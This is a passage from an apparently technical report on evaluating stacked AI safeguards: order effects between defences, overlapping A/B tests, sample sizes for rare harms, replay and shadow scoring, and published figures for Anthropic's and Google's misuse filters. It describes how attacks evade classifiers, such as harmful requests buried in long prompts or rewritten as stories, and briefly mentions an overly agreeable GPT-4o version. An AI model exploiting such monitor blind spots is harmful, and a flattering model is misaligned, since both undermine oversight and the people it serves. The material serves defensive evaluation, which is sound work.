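Token use was additive, because the anomaly detector and the reranker each made their own calls to a language model. The accuracy results provide much less evidence about interactions. Two defences never blocked anything, and the anomaly detector blocked only three messages per run, so the defences had few chances to affect one another. The reranker dropped fewer memories in the full stack than alone, but it was reading a different set of memories.

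Assembling the stack revealed a bug that separate tests had missed. Each defence's software wrapped around the next, so the reranker, which expected direct access to the memory store, failed on every question. The program crashed, so Bhowmik found and fixed the problem before the reported runs. If the program had skipped the reranker instead, the stack would have seemed to need less computation and be more accurate than it was. An earlier version of the code had a related flaw, treating a failed check as approval. Bhowmik now checks that every defence returns exactly one verdict for each item it should judge, which any team with several filters could copy.

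### Order effects and conflict checks

Earlier research on combined changes to a model mainly covered training and compression. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of methods that edit a model's facts, compress it or make it forget hazardous knowledge. They defined order sensitivity as the absolute difference between the results of applying two methods in each order. For one pair of editing and compression methods, the order changed the success of the edits by 24 percentage points but left the score on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, so a team that checked only general ability would have missed the difference.

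Applying the same two training methods in a different order can produce a different model. In one-at-a-time tuning of thresholds and a prompt, by contrast, two teams that end up with the same settings have the same system, regardless of which setting they chose first.

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) presents Def\Con, a method meant to predict which defences will conflict without running every combination. The first step is to check whether two defences act at the same stage (before, during or after training). If they do, Def\Con predicts a conflict when the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, because that may overwrite the earlier one. If the stages differ, it predicts a conflict when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a developer may mark a model as its own by training it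 to respond to a hidden pattern, and a later defence that removes such responses would erase the mark.

For larger combinations, Def\Con checks the defences in pairs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compatible and on conflicting combinations, was 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones. A simpler rule, which allows any defences that act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Duddu and colleagues ran the new tests on small image classifiers. Def\Con predicts whether each defence will still work, but not whether the model will remain useful, so it couldn't have predicted the 23 extra refusals in the seven-layer stack.

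*One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examined whether defending a language model against one risk changes its exposure to others. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of safety, privacy and fairness defences to six language models, in both orders. In 57 of 144 cases, the later defence reduced its target risk but weakened the protection from the earlier one. The researchers ran each case only once, so another training run might give a different count.

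The same pair of defences could conflict on one model and help on another. Applying a privacy method after safety training undid 70% of the safety gain on a small Gemma model. On a larger Gemma model, the same sequence reduced harmful answers from 27% to 14%. A check based only on the types of defence, like Def\Con, would give the same result for both models. A company that retrains its assistant to protect privacy should therefore measure leaks again, even if it has not changed the refusal training.

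### When separate tests are enough

Multiplying the miss rates of individual layers can predict their combined miss rate well when the layers use very different methods. Yang combined a language-model judge with a set of fixed text rules that use no model output. The rules missed 13.4% of dangerous agent actions and the judge missed 10.5%, so together they would miss 1.4% if their failures were independent. They actually missed 1.3%. This result depends on the kinds of action tested, since the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection drawn from areas they did not target.

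Improving one layer's score may not improve the whole stack. Extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% when Yang counted referrals to a human as misses. But in every stack of three judges that Yang tested, the judges already caught all the additional actions that the new rules stopped.

If a team saves each filter's verdict on every request, it can count the requests that pass all the filters instead of multiplying the filters' individual pass rates. This works for filters that read the same text and only block it. The count accounts for any overlap in what the filters block and gives the exact result for the test requests, including false refusals. If the team also saves the filters' scores, it can repeat the count for any combination of thresholds, as in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study.

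Alotaibi and Ahmed's figure of 60% came from a count of this kind, and it was too low because two of the layers changed the model's replies. A team has to test such layers together, but it doesn't have to run every combination of layers. Suppose a product has five filters that only block text and two optional layers that change replies, such as a stricter prompt and a majority vote. Turning each of the seven on or off gives 128 combinations. The team can generate replies under the four combinations of the reply-changing layers and have all five filters score the requests and replies without blocking anything. It can then calculate the results for all 128 from those four sets.

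This shortcut fails if a filter adds instructions to the system prompt. The team should also run the finished stack on the same requests. If the results differ from the calculation by more than the normal variation between replies, either the software has a fault like Bhowmik's or one of the filters is changing the replies.

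## Live randomised tests: how often simultaneous changes interact

Large web companies test so many changes at once that most of their users are in several experiments on a given day. Their data therefore show how often two changes interact in live use, although most of the changes are to ordinary features such as page layouts and search rankings.

### Many tests on the same users

If each user could take part in only one experiment, even a search engine as large as Microsoft's Bing could run only about a hundred tests at once before running out of users, according to *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, 2024).

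*Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) describes how Google gets around this limit by sorting its tests into layers and allowing each user into only one test per layer. Tests that might clash go into the same layer, so nobody gets both changes, while tests in different layers share users. In an example of a clash from Microsoft, one test turns an advertisement's text red and another turns its background red, so users who get both changes can't read it.

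The software usually picks each user's version using a random-looking number, which a hash function computes from the user's ID and the layer's name. The user gets the same version on every visit, and the numbers for different layers are unrelated.

Running independent tests on the same users produces factorial data without anyone planning a factorial experiment. If one team tests a lower threshold on half of all users and another team independently tests a stricter prompt on half, a quarter of the users get each of the four combinations. Each team's standard report gives only the main effect of its own change. To find the interaction, an analyst only has to match the two assignment lists and compare the averages for the four groups.

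Ye, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deep-Learning-Based Causal Inference for Large-Scale Combinatorial Experiments*, studied three tests on a video-sharing app. Each test tried a new algorithm on a different page, and the outcome was the total daily time users spent on the three pages. From the users who were in all three tests, the researchers sampled about 258,000 for each of the eight combinations of old and new algorithms. They rescaled the effects to protect the company's data, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

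| New algorithm on | Effect on viewing time |
|---|---|
| Page 1 | 0.76 |
| Page 2 | 0.27 |
| Page 3 | 1.09 |
| Pages 1 and 2 | 0.69 |
| Pages 1 and 3 | 2.30 |
| Pages 2 and 3 | 1.39 |
| All three pages | 2.12 |

Some pairs of changes interact, but the interactions happen to cancel out when all three changes are in place. The changes to pages 1 and 3 gain 2.30 together, instead of the 1.85 expected from adding their separate effects, and those to pages 1 and 2 gain 0.69 instead of 1.03. All three together gain 2.12, exactly the sum of their separate effects, so a manager who checked only the full package would conclude that the changes don't interact.

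The best combination leaves page 2 unchanged, although its lead of 0.18 over the full package could be due to chance. Changing only page 2 produced a larger gain of 0.27, which was still not statistically significant.

### Microsoft's search for interactions

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) reports a much broader check across four major products, each with hundreds of A/B tests a day on millions of users, in a part of the company that doesn't isolate tests from one another. For each product, the analysts picked one day and examined every pair of tests running that day. For every metric, they checked whether one test's effect depended on which version of the other test a user got.

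This produced hundreds of thousands of p-values, and 5% of them would fall below 0.05 by chance even if nothing interacted. After correcting for this, the analysts found no interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, they found interactions in about 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. They examined these cases by hand and found none in which a change had a significant positive effect with one version of the other test and a significant negative effect with the other version.

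Microsoft acknowledges that it could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in the other. It could also have missed much larger ones, because with 300,000 comparisons, an isolated interaction needs a p-value of about 1 in 6 million to count as significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of a given size, an interaction would have to be more than four times that size to have the same chance of passing this threshold.

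The overall distribution of p-values is more informative, because many moderate interactions would shift it towards low values even if none stood out. Microsoft found distributions very close to what chance would produce, so strong interactions can't be common in these products, but moderate ones could still be fairly frequent. An ordinary test detects an interaction half as large as the main effect only about 10% of the time. If one pair in ten had such an interaction, 5.5% of the p-values would fall below 0.05 instead of 5%, a difference that would be hard to see on a graph.

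There was also little reason to expect most of the pairs to interact. A product with 300 tests has 44,850 pairs, and a typical pair might combine a new search ranking with a new menu design. The rate of 1 in 50,000 is an average over all pairs, so it is weak evidence of how often two changes to the same part of a product interact.

### A contrary result from an online shop

Abbasi and colleagues found far more interactions at a large e-commerce company. They chose 27 tests that mattered to the company's managers and compared each with the 50 other tests that overlapped with it most. The data covered four months and almost 1.8 billion visits by more than 50 million users. In over half of the visits, the user encountered at least four other experimental changes, usually within a few minutes.

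On average, 21.4% of the overlapping changes significantly altered the main test's effect on purchases, compared with the 5% expected by chance. In 68% of the tests, the standard estimate was positive, but the estimate adjusted for the overlaps was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

The two studies counted different things. Abbasi and colleagues counted every result below p = 0.05, and with so many visits, even a trivial difference can reach that level. They also compared visits in which the shopper encountered the other change with visits in which the shopper didn't, a split that wasn't random. For example, only shoppers who go to the checkout see a new checkout page, and they are more likely to want to buy something. A search improvement might affect them differently even if the checkout page hadn't changed.

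The researchers' simulations support this explanation. The standard estimates were accurate when the simulated tests assigned users independently, even with strong interactions, and became biased only when the assignments were correlated, which independent hashing should prevent. The true rate of interaction between changes is therefore probably lower than 21.4%, and almost certainly higher than Microsoft's 1 in 50,000.

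### Estimating the combination that will launch

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes a tool at LinkedIn that estimates the effect of the combination of changes a team plans to launch. In the main example, one test compared five versions of a message on a subscription page, and another compared three designs for the whole page. The outcome was the conversion rate, the share of users who took the desired action.

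| Change | Analysis | Effect on conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Best new message | Separate | +36.9% |
| Best redesign | Separate | +26.2% |
| Best new message, old design | Joint | +62.3% |
| Best redesign, old message | Joint | +48.6% |
| Both | Joint | +96.0% |

The separate estimate for the redesign, +26.2%, is an average over users who each had one of the five messages. After the tests, everyone will have the same message, so that average will no longer apply. The joint analysis estimates +48.6% for launching the redesign with the old message.

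The joint analysis corrected the forecast, but it wasn't needed to choose the versions. Separate analysis had already ranked the same message and redesign first, although Hosseini argues that it couldn't have identified the best pair. The 96% gain may be an overestimate, because it is the highest of 14 possible combinations and was published without a margin of error.

The tool has to deal with users who reach only one of the tests. In this example, 58.5% of the affected users reached both, 9.1% reached only the message and 32.3% reached only the redesign. Launching both changes affects all three groups. The tool compares new with old versions inside each group, and then averages the differences according to the size of the groups:

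effect of launch = Σ (group's share of affected users) × (average outcome with the new versions − average outcome with the old versions)

In one of Hosseini's simulations, a pair of changes raises a metric by 11 for the 20% of users who reach both tests, but lowers it by 2 for the 30% who reach only the first and the 20% who reach only the second. The average effect across all three groups is +1.7, but an analyst who looked only at users in both tests would report +11.

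The method assumes that a user's version in one test doesn't affect whether the user reaches the other. Two LinkedIn notification tests violated this assumption. Of users with the old version of the first test, 4% reached the second, compared with 21% of those with the new version. The tool checks for such differences automatically and raised a warning in about 4% of the documented analyses. In an audit of about 50 analyses, 80–85% had changed or informed a decision. Teams had chosen what to analyse, often because they suspected a problem, so the audit can't show how common interactions are.

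Hosseini also presents a simulation in which running the tests separately or one after another leads to what he calls the worst combination. The first change adds 3 to the metric for each member who gets only that change, the second adds 4, and the two together subtract 3. For every 100 members, 21 reach only the first test, 21 reach only the second and 9 reach both.

| Launch | 21 members, first test only | 21 members, second test only | 9 members, both tests | Total per 100 members |
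|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +3 each | 0 | +3 each | 90 |
| Second change | 0 | +4 each | +4 each | 120 |
| Both | +3 each | +4 each | −3 each | 120 |

When the tests run simultaneously and the team analyses them separately, both changes look beneficial, so the team launches both. When the team tests and launches the first change before testing the second, the second still adds an average of 1 for each member who reaches it, so the team launches both again. With Hosseini's joint analysis, the team would launch only the second change, because it adds an average of 4 per affected member alone and the pair adds 2.35.

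But one of those averages covers 30 members and the other covers 51. Over the same 100 members, launching both changes does exactly as well as launching only the second, and launching only the first does worse. The joint analysis is still useful because it shows where the harm occurs. The company could give everyone the second change, and give the first only to members who don't reach the second, for a total of 183.

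The interaction does limited damage here because only 9 members in 100 encounter both changes. *Detecting interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) makes the general point that interactions matter less when two tests share little traffic. If all 100 members reached both tests, the first change alone would add 300, the second alone would add 400, and both together would subtract 300. Each change would then look harmful on average in simultaneous tests, and a team that analysed the tests separately would reject both changes. A team that tested the first change and then the second would keep only the first and gain 300.

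### Dividing the blame

Sometimes a company knows that its tests did harm overall and wants to find out which one was responsible. *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments* (Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues, 2022) studied three simultaneous tests that promoted new content on Amazon Music over two weeks in 2021. Together, the tests lowered the click rate by 1.27% compared with users who saw none of the promotions.

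Buchholz and colleagues divided this loss using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among the participants. A change's Shapley value is the average difference it makes when added, taken over every order in which the changes could be switched on one at a time. They calculated these values for each combination of active tests and weighted them by the share of users who had that combination.

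| | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect when analysed separately | −1.3% | −0.9% | −1.3% |
| Shapley value | −10.2% | +7.9% | +1.0% |

None of the separate effects was statistically significant. The Shapley values add up to the total loss and attribute it to the first test, which Buchholz and colleagues suggest switching off. However, the harm occurred in a small group of users who saw only that test's promotion, and it disappeared when the other two promotions were also active, as they were for about two thirds of users. Before switching off the first test, Amazon would need to compare users who had all three promotions with those who had only the other two.

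Shapley values have the same limitation for safeguards. In the earlier example, the lower threshold prevents 32 leaks a day if it is added before the stricter prompt and 3 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is the average, 17.5. With two changes, the Shapley value always equals the main effect in a balanced factorial design. It is a reasonable way to share credit between two teams, but a company that already has the stricter prompt would have only 3 more leaks a day if it went back to the old threshold.

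### Whether the web results apply to safeguards

Most changes to a website alter its main metrics by less than 1%, and small effects produce tiny interactions. If two changes each raise a metric by 1% and their effects multiply, together they raise it by 2.01%. The interaction is 0.01 percentage points, and detecting it would take about 40,000 times as many users as detecting either 1% effect. Web experiments would therefore appear to show no interactions even if every pair of effects multiplied.

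Safeguards often have much larger effects. Two safeguards that each halve leaks, and whose effects multiply, reduce 60 leaks a day to 15. If their effects added instead, no leaks would remain, so the interaction is 15 leaks a day. Detecting it takes only nine times as many users as detecting one of the main effects. An interaction this large also matters for decisions, because the second safeguard prevents half as many leaks as when tested alone.

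Safeguards also act on the same requests, so their tests overlap almost completely. The closest case in Hosseini's audit is three machine-learning models that served nearly all the same users. LinkedIn's standard reports credited the models equally for an improvement, but the joint analysis attributed most of it to one model.

The main assumption behind LinkedIn's method fails for filters in series, because the first filter determines what the second one receives. In the hypothetical product, lowering the input threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 reduces the harmful requests that reach the model from 150 a day to 70. If the team judges an output filter only by the requests that reach it, the two input thresholds will give it different kinds of requests to judge by. The team can avoid this by counting leaks among all users assigned to each of the four combinations, whether or not their requests reached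 the output filter. Random assignment makes this comparison valid, but the results are noisier because most users never send a harmful request.

Microsoft responds to concerns about undetected interactions by pointing out that most of its tests end in a decision to launch or drop a change, so the team needs to know only whether the change helps, not exactly how much. If we count only leaks, this reasoning holds for the lower threshold, because it prevents some leaks under either prompt.

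Judging each change by its separate average result fails once false refusals count as well. In the earlier calculation, where one leak counted as much as 100 false refusals, the lower threshold reduced the daily total by 1,715 under the current prompt but increased it by 1,185 under the stricter one. If the company tests both changes at once, each on half of its users, the separate reports show an average reduction of 265 for the threshold and 2,050 for the prompt. A company that therefore launches both ends up with a total of 4,180, compared with 2,995 for the stricter prompt alone.

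Microsoft's check for opposite effects would not have caught this mistake, because it covered one metric at a time, and only the balance between leaks and false refusals changes direction. A company that expects to launch the stricter prompt should therefore judge the threshold on the users who already have that prompt. This uses only half the users, but it measures the threshold's effect under the prompt the company expects to launch.

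Spotify's *Metric interaction effects* recommends keeping tests apart if they affect the same part of the product. Statsig's *Interaction detection*, a guide to a commercial testing platform, recommends overlapping tests in general but separating those that the experimenter expects to conflict. Under either rule, a team might put all its safeguard tests in one layer. No user would then have both the lower threshold and the stricter prompt, so the team could not tell from the data that the two changes largely prevent the same leaks.

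Running two tests on separate groups of users makes more sense when both tests loosen safeguards. If each change doubles the share of harmful requests that its layer lets through, and the layers fail independently, four times as many harmful requests will get through for the quarter of users with both changes as for the quarter with neither. The team can exclude that combination from the live test and study it offline first.

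## Live tests of safety measures: rare harms, replay and user protection

Most website tests measure common actions, such as clicking links or watching videos. Harmful answers are much rarer, so a live test of a safeguard may need millions of conversations to detect an effect. During the test, one group of users also has weaker protection than the other.

### The sample size for a rare harm

Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations ends in a harmful answer, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a change that lowers this rate by 20%. A yes-or-no outcome with a small probability p has a variance of about p, so the difference between two groups of n conversations has a variance of about 2p/n. As before, an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of 2.8 standard errors. If the change reduces the rate by a fraction r, the difference is rp, and each group needs

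n = 2 × 2.8² × p / (rp)² ≈ 15.7 / (r²p)

This comes to 3.9 million labelled conversations per group, or 3.5 million if we allow for the lower variance in the group with fewer harmful answers. With 3.9 million, the team should expect about 392 harmful answers in one group and 314 in the other.

The hypothetical product with 100,000 requests a day would need 78 days for this test, if each request is a separate conversation. Detecting an interaction of the same absolute size, 2 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations, takes four times as many conversations in total. That is 31 million, or more than ten months of traffic. Detecting an interaction half as large would take over three years.

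The required sample may be even larger, because one attacker can be responsible for many harmful conversations. If every attacker gets ten harmful answers, the team is in effect counting attackers, and there are only a tenth as many attackers as harmful answers, so it needs nearly ten times the sample.

Labelling is another obstacle. At 30 seconds each, one reviewer would need more than 30 years of full-time work to label 7.8 million conversations. A language model is faster, but even a low error rate greatly increases the number of conversations the test needs. If the model recognises every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 1,000, it flags 11 conversations per 10,000 in one group and 10.8 in the other. The test then needs 43 million conversations per group instead of 3.9 million.

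### Proxies and weighted samples

A team can measure something more common than harm, such as conversations with a high filter score. If 1% of conversations have a high score and a change reduces that share by 20%, 39,000 conversations per group are enough to detect the reduction. But the proxy can improve while the harm stays the same. Karne found that filters mostly catch requests that the model refuses anyway, so a change could halve the number of flagged requests without preventing a single leak. User ratings can also mislead, as they did in OpenAI's A/B tests of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o.

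Anthropic uses a more direct proxy, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After Claude replies, the system asks it whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a human should review the conversation. Answering requires little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

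If those rates applied to a million conversations of which 100 were harmful, reviewers could read about 10,000 flagged conversations and find 78 of the 100. This works well for finding abuse but less well for comparing two versions of an assistant, because the version being tested also assesses the conversations. A new model that is worse at recognising harm could produce more harmful answers and still flag fewer of them. To avoid this, the team can use one fixed classifier to assess both groups.

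Another option is to label a sample with a larger share of high-scoring conversations, then weight the results to match the whole traffic. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) tested this on online comments, of which 4.1% were toxic. Estimating that share to within a fifth of its value took 2,247 randomly chosen comments, but only a few hundred when a classifier's scores guided the sampling.

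The saving depends on how many harmful conversations get low scores. In the next table, a filter gives high scores to 1% of conversations, and the team divides its labels as efficiently as possible between high-scoring and low-scoring conversations.

| Sampling method | Share of harmful answers with low scores | Labels needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Makes no difference | 3.9 million |
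| Weighted by score | 20% | 1.1 million |
| Weighted by score | 1% | 154,000 |

Weighting reduces the number of labels required, but each group still needs at least 3.9 million conversations because the number of harmful ones varies by chance.

Reviewers rarely find anything harmful in low-scoring conversations, but a team that ignores them will miss any new attack that the filter doesn't recognise. Labelling only a few makes the estimate of total harmful conversations erratic. Suppose a million conversations include 80 harmful ones with high scores and 20 with low scores, and the team labels 5,000 from each band. About nine times in ten, it finds nothing harmful among the low scores and estimates a total of about 80. If it finds one, that conversation counts as 198 in the estimate, which rises to about 278.

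The weights also multiply reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly mark 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations as harmful, they add 990 false cases to an estimate that should be 100. A second reviewer should therefore check every positive label without knowing which group the conversation came from.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a related problem, estimating how often a model gives a harmful reply to a request it almost always answers safely. The method samples replies from a deliberately unsafe model and reduces the weight of each reply according to how much less likely the real model is to produce it. For example, if the real model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries, a team would need 10 million replies to see about 100 harmful ones. If the unsafe model gives the same harmful replies half the time, 1,000 replies contain about 500 of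 them, and each counts as 1/50,000 of a harmful reply. The estimate is too low if the unsafe model never produces some of the harmful replies the real model can give. The method also does not measure how often users send the request.

### Replay and shadow scoring

A team can learn a lot about a new filter without letting it act. In shadow scoring, the filter scores live traffic while the existing safeguards still make all the decisions. In a replay, the team applies the new filter or threshold to logged traffic.

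Both methods need far fewer conversations than an A/B test because they show what two settings would do with the same request. Suppose a new filter would block a fifth of the harmful answers that now reach users. A million conversations contain about 100 such answers. If the filter flags 20 of those 100, the team can be 95% confident that it catches between 13% and 29% of all such answers. An A/B test would need 7.8 million conversations for an 80% chance of showing that the filter has any effect. The team still has to find the 100 harmful answers, but it can reuse them to test other filters.

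As in the Jev study, a team can also use saved scores to evaluate any combination of thresholds from a single log, provided the filters only block text.

Shadow scoring can reveal mistakes that a small test set misses. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI-agent check that flags suspiciously repetitive text. The check had no false positives on four harmless test cases, but on its first day in shadow mode it flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule that day, before it could block anything, and the check raised no alarms in the next 26 days. That is encouraging, but a check with a 10% daily chance of a false alarm would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in 26 days.

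Logs are more useful for testing stricter settings than looser ones. If the current input filter blocks a request, the model never answers it, so the log contains no reply for the output filter to score. In the hypothetical product, raising the input threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would send 80 more harmful requests and 1,485 more harmless ones to the model each day. The team can test the looser setting by generating the missing replies without sending them to users and counting how many are harmful.

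Longer conversations are harder to replay. If a new filter would have blocked the second message, the user might not have sent the later messages or might have written them differently. Counting every later flag exaggerates how often the filter would interrupt people, so the team should count only the first block in each conversation. A new system prompt can change the conversation from the first reply. The team has to generate a new reply, but the user's next message in the log responds to the old one, which the new system might never have given.

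Some traffic may be missing from the logs. For example, Anthropic lets eligible business customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. If these customers do different work from other users, replaying the logs can give a wrong estimate of how a new filter will affect them.

Replay and shadow scoring do not show how people adapt to a safeguard, as attackers did in the earlier example when they responded to a strict threshold by disguising more of their requests.

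### Anthropic's and Google's production filters

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the filters it uses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems and asked outside testers to look for "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

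| System | Refusals on live traffic | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| One filter that reads the request and reply together | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| A probe, then the probe and a filter together | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system is the one meant for production. A probe of the model's activations checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a separate filter. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the filter's at 45%. Anthropic explains that the first stage can have more false positives because it only sends conversations on for a closer look. In a month of shadow scoring on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the filter, and the full system would have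 refused 0.05%.

This 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% in Cunningham and colleagues' table for their own version of the older design. They compare it instead with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a reduction of almost nine-tenths. The new design refuses more than the two-stage system before it, and its main advantage over that system is that it uses an eighth of the computation. At a rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 200 messages a week has nearly a 10% chance of at least one refusal that week, if refusals are independent.

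Filters with the same refusal rate in testing can behave differently in use. The researchers set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chats. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. Karne found a similar mismatch between two public collections. In Anthropic's tests, the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other filters, even though all were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

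The evidence on attacks is weaker than the number of attempts suggests, because few attacks succeeded. If the production system were no better than the one before it, testers would have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as good as the oldest design, the chance would have been about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent and don't account for the changes researchers made to the bounty rules and the protected models between rounds.

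In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a report on Google DeepMind's filters, Kramár, Engels and colleagues chose a threshold for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks by minimising a weighted sum of errors. The false-positive rate on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. The rarer attacks are, the more false refusals this weighting accepts for each attack stopped. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, it accepts about 1,000 extra false refusals to stop one more attack, and if 1 in 1,000 is, about 100.

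The next table shows the test errors of two probes. The researchers trained both on short prompts and selected the second for further experiments.

| Test requests | Error | Standard attention probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless questions about security | Flagged | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | Missed | 87.9% | 3.0% |
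| Attacks spread over several messages | Missed | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories | Missed | 43.4% | 42.5% |

The standard probe averages over the whole prompt, so a large amount of harmless code can hide a short harmful request. The selected probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest result. If a company used the standard probe and its users began pasting in whole codebases, its miss rate could rise from 10% to almost 90% without any change in settings.

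Kramár and colleagues also tested a probe with two thresholds, which handles requests with very low or very high scores itself and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their findings informed the filters that Google now uses in Gemini. However, the error rates come from test sets, several of them synthetic, and don't measure how often Gemini refuses users' requests.

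### Reports of fewer false refusals

Anthropic's more recent announcements give percentage reductions without the underlying rates. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an update had reduced how often this happened by about 85% in its testing. That could mean a fall from 2% of requests to 0.3%, or from 0.2% to 0.03%. For the update, staff rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the filter. They checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but the company didn't publish the threshold or the share of harmful requests that the new filter misses.

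Anthropic describes a change to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool, which are different measures. Part of the decrease came from a new policy that lets users search for software vulnerabilities, including some searches the company had previously meant to block. That part of the decrease doesn't show that the filters became more accurate.

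It is also unclear which refusals near the boundary count as false. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. It expects to allow many requests in the "low-risk dual use" category but still blocks a large fraction of them as a precaution. A reviewer could reasonably count those blocks as errors or as intended behaviour, and that choice could greatly change the measured false-refusal rate. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, the model's filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

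Other companies disclose even less. *SIRF* (2026) describes a moderation model that reviews an older model's decisions on live traffic. The newer model releases 20% of the harmless cases that the older one wrongly flagged, but the paper omits absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons. Another company could copy the setup but couldn't tell from these results how many false refusals it would avoid.

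### When the comparison group's safeguards change

Even with a concurrent control, a test can be hard to interpret if the company changes other safeguards while it runs. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) studied Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly chosen group of consenting users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while the others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but had no significant effect on users' political attitudes.

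Meta introduced emergency measures against election misinformation during the study. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that these measures had reduced misinformation in the comparison group's feed. They argued that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects users from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

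For example, if untrustworthy sources normally supplied 4% of the posts in both feeds, and emergency measures lowered that to 3% in the algorithmic feed alone, the chronological feed would appear to increase exposure by a third. Guess and colleagues stood by their results and replied that their paper had already acknowledged that a different period or algorithm might produce different results. Their comparison remains valid for the feeds users had that autumn. The dispute is about whether it also applies to the algorithm Facebook used at other times.

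The same can happen in a test of an AI safeguard. If a company tightens its output filter for everyone halfway through a test of a new prompt, the prompt's average effect over the whole test may not match its effect under either the old filter or the new one. The team should record every setting in both groups each day so that it can estimate the effect separately before and after the change. For rare harms, each estimate needs the full planned sample size, so an emergency change early in a 78-day test may mean starting again.

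### Protecting users during a test

An A/B test of a safeguard leaves some people without it. We can estimate how much harm this causes by multiplying the number of conversations in the control group by the reduction in the rate of harm:

extra harmful answers = n × rp ≈ 15.7 / r

If a safeguard reduces harm by 20%, the control group produces about 78 more harmful answers than it would with the safeguard. The probability p cancels out, so this number is the same however rare the harm is, and a rarer harm only makes the test longer. If the harm is spam, 78 extra cases may be acceptable, but no company could justify 78 extra answers that help people make biological weapons.

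Withholding a safeguard is easiest to defend when the team doesn't know whether it helps. A stricter prompt might prevent some leaks but also make the model refuse people who need medical advice, so giving it to everyone without a test could do more harm than a trial. A random control group is also fair when the company can't yet protect everyone, for instance because a new filter needs more computing power than the company has. In both cases, the possible harm should be mild and reversible, and the other safeguards should stay in place. Users' consent isn't enough, because the victims of a scam or a cyberattack usually aren't the people who agreed to the test.

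When these conditions don't hold, a company can test only settings stricter than the current ones. The control group then keeps its existing protection, and the main risk is extra false refusals in the other group. This design can't show whether loosening a setting is safe. To study that, the team can start by generating replies to logged requests without showing them to users, and then try the looser setting with vetted users. Anthropic already gives approved security and biology professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. A trial with such users can show how many false refusals a looser setting removes, but it includes too few attackers to measure leaks.

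The team can also exclude severe harms from the test. It might randomise the threshold for spam and keep the filters for weapons and child abuse material the same for everyone. It then has to study the severe categories with attack tests like Anthropic's, because a result for spam may not apply to more skilled and persistent attackers.

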